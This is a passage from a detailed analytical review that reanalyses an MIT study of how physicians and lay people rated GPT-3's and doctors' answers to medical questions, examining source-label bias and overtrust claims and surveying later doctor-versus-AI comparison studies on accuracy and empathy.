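| Blind | Accuracy | 8.24 (0.93) | 8.11 (0.96) | 0.23 |
| Blind | Strength | 7.73 (1.32) | 7.65 (1.31) | 0.57 |
| Blind | Completeness | 7.43 (1.48) | 7.23 (1.56) | 0.27 |
| Told | Accuracy | 8.12 (1.58) | 7.00 (0.90) | < 0.0001 |
| Told | Strength | 7.60 (1.48) | 7.13 (1.19) | 0.003 |
| Told | Completeness | 7.29 (1.59) | 6.29 (1.37) | < 0.0001 |

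Physicians who didn't know the source of the answers rated the doctors' answers slightly higher than the AI's on all three scales, but none of the differences was significant. Physicians who were told the source rated the doctors' answers significantly higher on all three.

The accuracy averages are easier to picture as counts. Each answer's score is the sum of three ratings, and three maybes add up to 6, so the amount above 6 is the number of yeses minus the number of noes. Over 150 answers and 450 ratings, physicians who didn't know the source gave the doctors' answers 336 more yeses than noes, and GPT-3's answers 316 more. Physicians who were told the source gave the doctors' answers 318 more, but GPT-3's only 150 more. The two groups therefore differed because the physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers lower, not because they rated their colleagues' answers higher.

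### The interaction test

This time the team tested the difference between the two gaps directly. It used a two-way analysis of variance, which checks whether the gap between doctors' and AI answers depends on the condition. For accuracy, the size of this interaction is:

(8.12 − 7.00) − (8.24 − 8.11) = 1.12 − 0.13 = 0.99

For accuracy, the gap between ratings of doctors' and AI answers was about one point larger among physicians who were told the source than among those who weren't (p = 0.0000001). This interaction was 0.81 points for completeness (p = 0.001) and 0.38 points for strength (p = 0.08). The preprint correctly reports an interaction only for accuracy and completeness.

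Subtracting one gap from the other also removes any general difference in strictness between the two groups of physicians. If the physicians who were told the source had simply been stricter, they would have marked down the doctors' answers as well, but they barely did.

### What "strength" measured

The strength rating recorded how definite an answer was, on a scale from very passive to firm advice, and did not measure quality. According to the rating form, an inaccurate answer could still be strong. For the compiled scores, the team evidently converted the scale's three values to 1, 2 and 3. The preprint states that physicians who were told the source rated the AI answers "significantly lower in all three metrics", but the lower strength rating means only that they found those answers less definite, which is not necessarily a fault.

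Whether an answer should be firm depends on the question. The doctor who answered "No" about lung surgery was right to be firm. But nobody had good data on marijuana and pacemakers, so a firm answer to that question would have been worse than GPT-3's cautious one.

A physician can judge a text's strength, meaning how definite it is, from its wording without checking any medical facts, so knowing the source should make little difference to this rating. Yet physicians who were told the source rated GPT-3's texts 0.51 points lower for strength than blind physicians did. This suggests that they marked the texts down generally rather than because they found errors. The evidence is weak, though, because people may interpret the strength scale differently and the interaction was not significant.

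### Lay participants and physicians side by side

Blinded lay participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the doctors' answers. Blinded physicians had no clear preference between doctors and AI, though their average ratings leaned slightly towards the doctors. The two groups did not answer the same questions or read the same answers, so the difference in their ratings is not good evidence that physicians noticed problems lay people missed.

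Physicians rated accuracy, while lay participants rated validity, which they could interpret in several ways. Only lay participants rated trustworthiness, so the study has no data on physicians' trust in the answers. Physicians rated all 150 AI answers, but half of the AI answers shown to lay participants were ones physicians had judged accurate. That selection doesn't explain the whole difference. If the 60 AI answers in the lay experiments were typical of their groups, all 150 would have averaged about 4.17 for trustworthiness among lay participants, still above the 3.85 for doctors' answers.

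The questions put to lay participants and physicians were most similar on completeness. On average, lay participants rated the AI answers as more complete than the doctors' answers, significantly so for the high-accuracy ones, while physicians who didn't know the source rated them as slightly less complete. The wording of the questions may explain some of this difference. On the physicians' scale, answers lost marks for unnecessary as well as missing information, so an answer that twice recommended consulting a healthcare provider could lose marks for the repetition. Lay participants were asked whether the answer was "complete and satisfactory", and a reader could well find the same repetition reassuring.

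Physicians also understand other physicians' writing more easily than lay people do. In the examples printed in the preprint, one doctor warns the parent of a coughing baby that "it could be RSV" (respiratory syncytial virus), and another tells the person with headaches to see "the PCP" (primary care provider). Physicians know these abbreviations, but many lay readers would have to look them up, and they would be unlikely to call an answer satisfactory if they didn't understand it. The physicians' form had no item on whether a patient could follow the answer. If it had included one, the doctors' answers might have lost their small lead.

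Other researchers have found a similar split. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, a paper comparing the views of young people and health professionals, summarises several earlier comparisons. In one, Kim and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with those of sleep specialists. Lay people found ChatGPT more helpful and more empathic. Professionals agreed about the empathy but found the specialists' answers more helpful. Lay people and professionals do not always disagree, however. In Vowels's study of relationship counselling, participants rated ChatGPT's answers above those of relationship experts, and professional therapists also judged the AI's answers helpful and empathetic.

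### What the abstract says about experts

Physicians who didn't know the source gave AI answers slightly lower average ratings for accuracy and completeness than doctors' answers, and those who were told it gave AI answers much lower ones. The statement in the preprint's abstract that "both experts and non-experts exhibited bias", finding AI answers "more thorough and accurate than Doctors' responses", is therefore wrong about the experts. It can't be quite right about the lay participants either, since nobody asked them about accuracy.

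The mistake may come from the sentence before it in the abstract, which correctly states that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. Their average accuracy rating was 8.11 when they didn't know the source and 7.00 when they were told. Both averages are for AI answers, but "higher than when physicians knew the source" seems to have become "higher than doctors' answers" during drafting. The preprint's discussion correctly describes the experts as more critical of answers they knew to be AI-generated.

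The error matters because it changes how one would explain the ratings. If experts and lay people both preferred the AI's answers for accuracy, that would suggest the answers really were better, whereas a preference among lay people alone would suggest that the style of the answers had influenced them.

### What this means for the "low accuracy" label

The team describes the first four physicians' ratings as the "ground truth" about GPT-3's accuracy. All four knew that an AI had written the answers. To enter the high-accuracy group, an answer needed a total score of 10 out of 12, or an average of 2.5 per physician. Three of those four physicians gave the AI answers an average of 2.33 for accuracy, while the blind physicians gave the same answers 2.70. The average AI answer therefore reached the 2.5 cutoff only in the ratings from physicians who didn't know its source.

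The preprint does not report how many AI answers would have counted as low accuracy in the blind ratings, but the mean and standard deviation set a limit. With three raters, the original line of 2.5 falls between compiled scores of 7 and 8. For a whole-number score x, the expression (9 − x)(8 − x) / 2 equals 0 if x is 8 or 9, and at least 1 if x is 7 or lower. Its average therefore can't be smaller than the share of answers that scored 7 or lower:

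share scoring 7 or lower ≤ [SD² + (8.5 − mean)² − 0.25] / 2 = (0.93 + 0.15 − 0.25) / 2 ≈ 0.42

At most 42% of the AI answers scored 7 or lower. The true share was probably well below that, because 42% would require an odd distribution in which almost no answer scored exactly 8. A similar calculation shows that at most 14% scored 6 or lower, the team's cutoff for low accuracy with three raters. Physicians who were told the source had put 44% of the answers in the low-accuracy group. The cutoffs differ, so the comparison is inexact, but physicians who didn't know the source would very likely have rated fewer answers low in accuracy.

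If every physician lowered their ratings of all AI answers by the same amount, the 66 answers in the low-accuracy group would still be the worst of the 150. That would make them worse than the other AI answers, but not necessarily bad or worse than the doctors' answers.

There is some reason to doubt even the ranking. Compiled scores spread out more when raters mark down the same answers than when each marks down different ones. If the three physicians who were told the source had been equally strict but had not agreed at all about which AI answers were better, the standard deviation of their compiled scores would have been at least 0.82. It was 0.90, which allows an average correlation of only about 0.1 between any two of them. Their scores for doctors' answers had a standard deviation of 1.58, which is possible only if they agreed to a fair extent about which of those answers were poor.

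This reasoning is not conclusive. The real agreement about AI answers could have been higher if one physician was much stricter than the others, and the fourth physician's ratings also counted in the sorting. But it is consistent with the possibility that many of the physicians' "maybe" ratings expressed a general wariness of AI text rather than an objection to specific content. Checking the individual ratings would settle the question quickly.

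Shekar and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they relied on for the truth could be biased, but they don't consider how such bias would affect the groups on which the lay experiments depend.

### Whether lay participants overtrusted the AI answers

The lay trust scale and the physicians' accuracy scale have no common unit, so we can't tell how much trust an answer with a compiled score of 8 deserves. We can only compare trust in AI answers with trust in doctors' answers. If lay participants trusted both equally, and the AI answers were clearly less accurate, the participants trusted the AI too much relative to the doctors. The overtrust claim therefore holds only if the doctors' answers were more accurate.

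Physicians who didn't know the source rated AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers overall. Their combined ratings were 0.13 points higher for doctors' answers, with a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.35. Even the upper end is just over a tenth of a point per physician on a scale from 1 to 3. At least 70% of their accuracy ratings of AI answers were a plain "yes". A person who trusted AI answers about as much as doctors' answers would therefore have been close to these physicians' view.

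Physicians who were told the source, however, rated the doctors' answers well above the AI's. If those ratings were accurate, lay participants were wrong to trust the two equally.

The claim in the study's title depends mainly on the low-accuracy AI answers, which lay participants trusted about as much as the doctors' answers. These AI answers each scored at most 9 out of 12, or an average of 2.25 per physician, whereas the doctors' answers averaged 2.71 when physicians were told the source. This gap of at least 0.46, despite similar lay trust, is the study's best evidence of overtrust.

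The gap must have been smaller in the blind ratings, where all 150 AI answers averaged 2.70. Even if the blind physicians had given three yeses to every one of the 84 high-accuracy answers, the 66 low-accuracy ones would still have averaged 2.32, only 0.42 below the doctors' answers. That is less than the smallest gap in the ratings by physicians who were told the source. If the high-accuracy answers only matched the doctors' average, the low-accuracy ones would have averaged 2.65, a gap of 0.10. Lay participants probably did trust the low-accuracy answers too much relative to the doctors' answers, but perhaps by very little.

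Preferring the high-accuracy AI answers to the doctors' answers may not have been a mistake. The physicians who were told the source gave each of these AI answers at least 2.5, so the AI average could have been above or below the doctors' average of 2.71.

Some of the doctors' answers were poor, too. When physicians were told the source, their compiled scores for the doctors' 150 answers had a mean of 8.12 and a standard deviation of 1.58, which means at least ten answers scored 6 or lower. The team classes that range as low accuracy for three raters. If any of those answers were among the 30 that lay participants read, trusting them was as much a mistake as trusting a bad answer from GPT-3. The team didn't split the doctors' answers by accuracy, so the study can't show whether lay participants noticed bad advice from a doctor any better than bad advice from an AI.

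A proper test of the claim would compare the blind accuracy scores of the 30 low-accuracy AI answers in the lay experiments with those of the 30 doctors' answers, and the team must already have both sets of scores.

### How far nine physicians can be trusted

The very small p-values for the physicians who were told the source suggest only that these three physicians would probably favour doctors again if they rated more answers of the same sort. They don't show that other physicians would do the same, because the t-tests treat the 150 compiled scores as independent and ignore who gave the ratings. The team used a model that accounts for differences between raters in the lay experiments, but not here.

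The evidence is weaker when the test counts physicians instead of answers. Each of the nine physicians in the comparison has a gap between their average rating for doctors' answers and their average for AI answers. There are 84 ways to pick three physicians out of nine, so even if the three who were told the source had the three largest gaps, chance would produce that result one time in 84. That is a p-value of 0.012, or 0.024 if the opposite result is also counted. Nine physicians could not provide stronger evidence on this test, and both values are far larger than one in ten million.

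The team also didn't assign physicians to conditions at random. The physicians who were told the source of each answer were those the team had recruited first, for another task. Subtracting one group's gap from the other's corrects for general strictness, as explained above, but not for differences in taste. If three physicians happened to dislike GPT-3's style, they would have rated its answers lower even without knowing the source.

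The physicians who were told the source also had more opportunity to tire of the AI answers, because they scored all 150 of them before seeing any doctor's answer. The blind physicians read half as many, mixed with doctors' answers. Of the five AI answers printed in the preprint, one begins "There is no one definitive test" and another "There is no definitive answer". Anyone who reads 150 such answers in a row may start to find them evasive, and the doctors' answers that followed may have seemed refreshingly direct by comparison.

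It is also unclear how blind the blind ratings were. The preprint includes only one form for physicians, headed "Seeking Medical Expert Validation of AI-Generated Responses to Medical Inquiries", and doesn't describe what the blind group read instead or report whether the team asked them to guess the sources. Physicians might easily have recognised HealthTap's style. If they did, they knew the source of some answers they were meant to rate blind, and the true effect of knowing the source would be larger than the study found.

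The interaction test shows that physicians who were told the source rated differently from those who were blind to it, but not which group was right, so the effect may not be the bias that the preprint says the test confirmed. Physicians who know that a text came from an AI, and that AI makes things up, have good reason to read it more carefully, and they may have found real mistakes that the blind physicians missed. If so, their ratings would be the better guide to accuracy, the low-accuracy group would be correctly named, and the overtrust claim would be stronger.

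The team could test whether readers are biased against AI or just careful by deliberately adding errors to some answers and then labeling all the answers' sources at random, as in Experiment 3. Careful readers would give lower ratings only to the faulty answers labeled as AI, while biased readers would also give lower ratings to the correct ones with that label.

### Newer evidence on physicians and source labels

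*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pattern similar to the MIT physicians' among people who rated how useful they found advice on ethical dilemmas. When they could see the source, they rated an expert's advice 0.28 points higher than AI's on a seven-point scale. When they couldn't, AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not significant. Showing the source shifted the gap by 0.39 points in the expert's favor (95% interval 0.22 to 0.57), in a model that accounted for differences between participants and between dilemmas. The participants weren't rating medical answers, but the MIT physician data needed the same test of whether showing the source changed the gap.

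Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, reported in August 2026 that about 75% of studies on the topic have found "algorithm aversion". People with this tendency distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. This fits the MIT study, where physicians seem to have reacted more to the source than lay people did.

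*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, a report from October 2026, counts against a penalty for AI. In the randomized study it describes, internal medicine faculty rated AI's consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted the recommendations about equally often, whichever source they believed the advice came from. This is better evidence than the MIT comparison because the study was randomized and measured both how physicians rated the advice and whether they adopted it. How strongly it counts against a penalty depends on how small a difference the study could have detected. The tasks also differed, since a physician who asks for a consultation wants help with a case, whereas the MIT physicians' job was to find fault.

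Physicians' attitudes have also changed since the MIT team collected its ratings. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Over 80% reported using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. More than three-quarters considered it an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65%. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. Physicians who read AI summaries every week may be less suspicious of them than physicians were in 2023, though 40% of respondents were still equally excited and concerned about AI.

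Physicians who didn't know the source had not preferred doctors' answers to GPT-3's, but those who rated a newer AI, CaBot, preferred it to a human expert. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* reports that five internists scored 44 diagnostic discussions of 22 cases without being told whether CaBot or the expert had written them. They consistently rated CaBot's higher for the quality of the diagnosis, the reasons given, the citations and how engaging the text was. However, they mostly misjudged which texts were CaBot's, so if they marked down text they believed was AI-written, they usually lowered the human expert's score.

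Physicians who rate AI answers lower can also still follow AI advice. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output. Each physician worked through six written cases with AI advice available. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, but the AI suggested ALS, citing a muscle test that the physicians had never seen. Physicians with access to the faulty suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions were all accurate.

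These physicians knew the advice came from an AI and had learned how to check it, but the errors still lowered their scores. Bihorac also cites a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw systematically biased AI predictions than when they worked unaided. Both results are evidence against the more flattering explanation of the MIT data, that physicians who know they are reading AI text reliably catch its mistakes. However, the MIT physicians only had to judge the answers, which is easier than judging them while trying to reach a diagnosis.

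## What other blind comparisons of doctors and AI have found

Physicians who rated CaBot blind were more impressed than those who had rated GPT-3, so the model evidently matters. But Shekar and colleagues expect their findings about lay people to hold for newer models, because these share GPT-3's architecture and training methods and can still produce false information. They think the problems will persist and may grow.

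This argument shows that a newer model can mislead people, but not how often it will. That depends on two things:

share of answers that mislead a reader = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the reader accepts

The second factor depends mostly on readers, so it could well apply to newer models too. Someone who saw nothing wrong with GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery won't know more medicine when reading a newer model's answer, and may do worse if the mistakes are subtler. Even professionals find it hard to agree on errors. The three evaluators in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues agreed almost perfectly on whether they preferred the hospital's answer or ChatGPT's (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much less on which answers contained factual errors (an alpha of 0.49). The expert found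 errors in 12 of the hospital's 70 answers, and the beginner found errors in four.

The first factor depends on the model. In the MIT study, 44% of GPT-3's answers were of low accuracy, and lay participants called 87% of those they saw valid, so about 38% of its answers would be both low in accuracy and accepted. That overestimates harm, since many low-accuracy answers were merely debatable. But if a newer model were wrong 5% of the time, its answers would mislead readers at most 5% of the time, even if they accepted every mistake. Overtrust would also shrink, even if people got no better at spotting errors, because the same level of trust would be better deserved. So even if Shekar and colleagues are right about readers, the claim in the study's title doesn't automatically apply to newer models.

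AI models' error rates on medical exam questions have fallen a lot. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Singhal, Tu and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, a close relative of the model used in the MIT study, scored 60.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their own model, Google's Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%. By 2026, Google's Gemini was correctly answering 97.4% of a sample of 500 such questions, according to the technology news site TechTarget.

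Researchers at Penn State reported in June 2026 that chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports a worse result from another 2026 study, but its researchers had designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation. There is no single error rate to put into the formula, and a low rate on exam questions doesn't guarantee a low one on a worried person's less tidy, two-sentence question.

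The length and polish of answers also depend on the model. GPT-3's answers were about as short as the doctors', but in most later comparisons the AI's answers were much longer.

### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

The best-known comparison is the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study that the MIT team set out to complement. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit's AskDocs forum. Three raters from a group of five health professionals, all coauthors, judged each pair of replies without knowing which reply came from ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

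ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ayers and colleagues checked whether length explained the result by looking only at longer physician replies. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% for physician replies above the median length and to 62.0% for the longest quarter. But that quarter started at 62 words, so the check still mostly compared long chatbot replies with short physician ones and didn't test preferences at equal length.

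The HealthTap doctors in the MIT study wrote about as much as the doctors on Reddit, and GPT-3 wrote no more than they did. Physicians who rated the MIT study's answers blind had no clear preference. This is only rough evidence, but length probably explains part of ChatGPT's win. It can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT was also a newer model tuned for conversation.

The raters' overall preference also reflected more than medical quality. They scored replies for quality and empathy but did not rate accuracy separately. One person had hit their head on a metal bar while running and asked whether to see a doctor. The physician's reply, a list of warning signs, averaged 4.67 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.33 for ChatGPT's. All three raters still preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33.

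Google's researchers asked clinicians to write answers instead of taking them from forums. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) compared these with answers from Med-PaLM, the predecessor of Med-PaLM 2, to 140 questions of the kind consumers ask. A separate panel of nine clinicians rated the answers blind, with one clinician per answer. They judged 92.9% of each set to be in line with scientific consensus, but found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and 1.4% of the clinicians'.

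Singhal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Med-PaLM 2. The physicians who wrote the human answers had no time limit, could look things up, and knew they were writing for a lay reader. A pool of 15 physicians rated answers to the 140 questions one at a time, and scored Med-PaLM 2's answers and the physicians' answers about equally. When raters compared pairs of answers to 1,066 questions side by side, they favoured Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine criteria, including medical consensus, where they chose its answer 72.9% of the time. The physicians' answers did better on the ninth, avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant content.

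| Study | Blind raters | Source of doctors' answers | Typical length, doctors and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, physician ratings | 6 physicians | HealthTap volunteers | 47 and 40–44 words | No clear difference |
| Ayers and colleagues | 5 health professionals | Reddit volunteers | 52 and 211 words | AI preferred in 78.6% of evaluations |
| *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* | 9 clinicians | Clinicians writing for the study | 338 and 566 characters | Equal on consensus, more incorrect content from AI |
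| Singhal and colleagues, side by side | 15 physicians | Physicians writing for the study | 338 and 794 characters | AI preferred on eight of nine criteria |

Raters notice small differences more easily when they compare answers side by side, and the larger number of questions made those differences easier to detect. The MIT team didn't use side-by-side comparison or as many questions, so its physicians might have shown a preference in a test like Google's second one.

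Six lay people in India with no medical background also rated Med-PaLM 2's answers. Singhal and colleagues highlight that these raters considered the answers more helpful and relevant than those of the older Med-PaLM. That is a comparison of two AIs, so it doesn't show whether lay people prefer AI to doctors.

### Lay people and professionals rating the same answers

Several other teams have come closer than the MIT team to having lay people and professionals judge the same thing.

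Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, recruited 1,454 Americans online to rate replies to 65 of the questions whose replies Ayers's professionals had judged. Each person read one reply and was told, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. The ratings were not blind, but both kinds of reply appeared under both labels, so one can still compare the texts.

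The lay participants and the professionals agreed closely on quality. The professionals had rated ChatGPT's replies 0.87 points higher than the physicians' on a five-point scale. The lay participants rated them 0.84 points higher under the label "chatbot" and 0.97 points higher under the label "physician". They also trusted ChatGPT's replies more, by 0.82 points under either label. That is twice the advantage that GPT-3's high-accuracy answers had in the MIT study's blind ratings.

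Lay participants saw a smaller difference in empathy than the professionals did: 0.65 to 1.07 points, depending on the analysis, compared with 1.50. The format may have contributed, since the professionals read both replies together and a curt reply looks worse beside a warm one. These results don't suggest that warm prose wins over lay people more easily than experts.

Ruben and colleagues also had eleven students, who didn't know that AI was involved, code the wording of the replies. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed more rushed, as one might expect of doctors answering strangers in their spare time. They averaged 2.42 on a scale from 1 to 3, and ChatGPT averaged 1.11. The replies did not differ in medical jargon.

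In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster and colleagues (2024) had patients rate answers without knowing whether a doctor or ChatGPT had written them. They took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public, and asked ChatGPT-4 to reply as if it were a physician. For empathy, the 64 patients gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 and gave the specialists 2.70, according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from July 2026. Physician raters also found ChatGPT more empathetic.

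Other results are less consistent. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues in which rheumatologists and people with lupus rated answers about the disease for empathy, on a scale from 0 to 10. For answers in Chinese, the rheumatologists rated ChatGPT-4 significantly higher than the human specialists (by 0.48 points), while the patients' difference was small and not significant (0.18). For answers in English, the patients rated ChatGPT-4 significantly higher (by 1.32 points), while the rheumatologists' difference was not significant (0.13). If lay people were simply easier to impress, the patients should have shown the larger difference in both languages.

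Patients can also prefer doctors by a wide margin. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a 2025 study about people with cancer, a patient panel rated replies from physicians and a chatbot for completeness and trustworthiness, two of the qualities in the MIT study. When the messages called for patient education, the panel's ratings of the two sources did not differ significantly on either quality. Messages about medical decisions gave a very different picture:

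| Patients' ratings of replies about medical decisions | Physicians | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully complete | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| Not or only slightly trustworthy | 6.7% | 49.3% |

These patients were critical of the chatbot. They may have noticed vagueness rather than errors, since a patient who has to choose a treatment can see that a reply is incomplete if it doesn't commit to one. The kind of question probably matters too, because a model's training data contains plenty of general information about diseases, while a decision depends on the particular patient.

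### Empathy ratings

In October 2025, the *British Medical Bulletin* published a review by Howcroft and colleagues that pooled the research on empathy. They found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals, including the studies by Ayers, Armbruster and Xu. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals. The other two studies were about dermatology.

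Thirteen studies had usable data, all for ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20). As with trust in the MIT study, where the figure for high-accuracy AI answers was 61%, this converts into the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply beats a randomly chosen human one:

Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 73%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value.

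The average hides enormous variation. Individual results ran from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of human dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT over staff who answer patients' complaints. For the nine GPT-4 studies, the average was 1.03 and the estimated variance of the true effect between studies was 0.19. These figures allow a prediction interval, which is the range where the true effect in another, similar study would probably fall:

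1.03 ± 2.36 × √(0.19 + 0.16²), or about −0.07 to 2.13

Here 0.16 is the standard error of the average, and 2.36 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with so few studies. So another GPT-4 study could plausibly find anything from no advantage to a very large one, depending on who the humans were and what task they had.

The studies with more realistic or better-tested methods tended to find a smaller advantage for AI. Only one used a validated empathy questionnaire rather than a question written for the study, and its difference was 0.15. Only two had professionals replying to their own patients with access to the records. One of these favoured ChatGPT by 0.48, and the other was the dermatology study that favoured humans by 0.99. Ayers's Reddit comparison had a difference of 1.91. Three studies are too few to prove that better designs shrink the effect, especially since they covered different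 specialties, but it would be unwise to quote the 73% as though it applied to a patient's own doctor.

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a scoping review from September 2026, notes that higher empathy ratings sometimes accompanied lower agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. A wrong answer may do more harm when it is warm, if warmth makes people more likely to act on it.

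### Comparisons with newer models

Most of this work is on models from 2022 to 2024. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, tested newer models on health questions from Reddit. Assessors agreed or disagreed with statements in ten areas about replies from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and users whom the forum had tagged as physicians. Agreement was above 90% in nine areas for Gemini and in seven for GPT-5. For the physicians' replies, disagreement was at least 45% in nine areas.

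GPT-5 fell short of 90% on empathy, recognising uncertainty and giving references, and it drew significantly more disagreement than Gemini on empathy and references. The physicians' replies did about as well as the AI's only on references. The size of the AI's lead is hard to interpret because the rubric favours replies that cover all ten of its areas, which a volunteer writing three sentences on Reddit isn't trying to do. The study is good evidence that current chatbots write fuller replies than forum doctors, but weaker evidence that they know more medicine.

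The largest recent evaluation compared AI systems with each other and included no doctors' answers. A team at NYU Langone Health published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The team compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for medical professionals. The general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Medicine*, a report by the German technology news site heise. The team used 500 exam-style questions, 500 items from HealthBench (which measures agreement with expert clinicians), and 100 real queries that physicians had put to language models. Twelve clinicians reviewed the answers to the real queries blind and in random order.

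The general models outperformed the specialised tools in all three parts. On the exam questions, the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The lowest-scoring general model was only 0.6 percentage points ahead of OpenEvidence, so the general models' lead as a group was partly due to Gemini and GPT.

In this comparison, the chatbots that anyone can use were at least as accurate as products built for professionals. This bears on the argument about GPT-3, because lay people now have better grounds for trusting such chatbots than they did in 2022. The comparison is not evidence that AI beats doctors, because AI wrote all the answers. It is even weaker evidence that patients trust AI more, because the queries came from physicians and clinicians judged the answers.

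Even this narrower result is disputed. JMIR, a publisher of medical research, reported that the study had been criticised over its researchers' dealings with OpenEvidence. Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped to develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers blind. Blinding stops raters from favouring a product by name, but it doesn't affect the earlier choices of questions, settings and scoring, which can favour one product just as effectively.

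### Weaknesses of these designs

In many of these studies, the doctors were not paid to write their answers. Six of the 15 studies in the empathy review took questions or replies from public forums, where doctors can't examine the person or open a medical record. Some of these doctors, like those on HealthTap, also face a strict length limit. The comparison is fair for the many people whose realistic alternative to a chatbot is a forum, but it isn't a fair measure of what the same doctors would tell their own patients.

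Google's researchers dealt with this by having physicians write answers for the study, without a time limit, and Med-PaLM 2 still won most of the side-by-side comparisons. This is better evidence for the quality of AI's medical content than any result from Reddit. But those physicians didn't know who was asking either, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the physicians no clinical scenario and no examples of what raters would consider a good answer.

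Length is a harder problem because it is partly a fault in the comparison and partly a real advantage. *Empathy AI in healthcare* found that longer replies tended to be rated as more compassionate. Howcroft and colleagues include a study of breast reconstruction questions in which medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies as significantly more empathetic than those of surgeons and other providers. The difference was no longer significant when ChatGPT wrote brief replies (p = 0.125), but the study was small, so this doesn't show that the advantage had disappeared.

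An AI's longer reply may well be better for the patient, and trimming it to match the doctor's would then remove something useful. But a long reply can also be too much. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, a study from March 2026, found that chatbots' replies were longer and more detailed but also harder to read. It is probably best to compare replies both at their natural length and at equal length. The MIT study compared replies of equal length, more or less by accident, which gives it an advantage over most newer studies.

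Comparing single replies puts doctors at a further disadvantage. The March 2026 study found that physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, as at the start of an appointment, while chatbots usually listed possible explanations straight away, sometimes adding a question. A rater judging completeness will mark down a reply made up of questions, even if asking them is the safest thing to do. Some researchers, including Ruben and colleagues, remove such replies, which makes the comparison neater but leaves out part of what doctors are good at. Shekar and colleagues call the restriction to single replies a "crucial" limitation of their own study, and Singhal and colleagues point out that a model, too, might do better to ask for more information.

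A randomised trial by Wan and colleagues, also in the empathy review, came closer to real conversation. It covered 2,164 live queries at a hospital's outpatient reception. Software turned patients' speech into text for a model based on GPT-3.5 and read the model's replies aloud. The AI again scored higher for empathy, by 0.79 standard deviations. However, the AI was compared with reception nurses, staff supervised it and could block unsafe replies, and the raters read transcripts, which lack tone of voice and gesture.

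Howcroft and colleagues found that in all 15 studies, the raters were clinicians, students, lay people or patients standing in for others, not the patients who had asked the questions. People with the same disease, as in the lupus study, are better raters than Prolific participants imagining a stranger's symptoms, because they know which worries a good reply should address. But they still have nothing at stake in the particular answer. Someone reading about their own symptoms might notice that a reply doesn't fit them, or might be too anxious to read it critically, and an observer's rating can't show which would happen.

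## What people do with AI medical advice outside rating studies

The MIT team asked lay participants whether they would follow an answer, but nobody in the study had to act on one. Trials that give people a chatbot and a medical problem are closer to real use, because participants have to decide what to ask and how to interpret the replies.

### The Oxford trial

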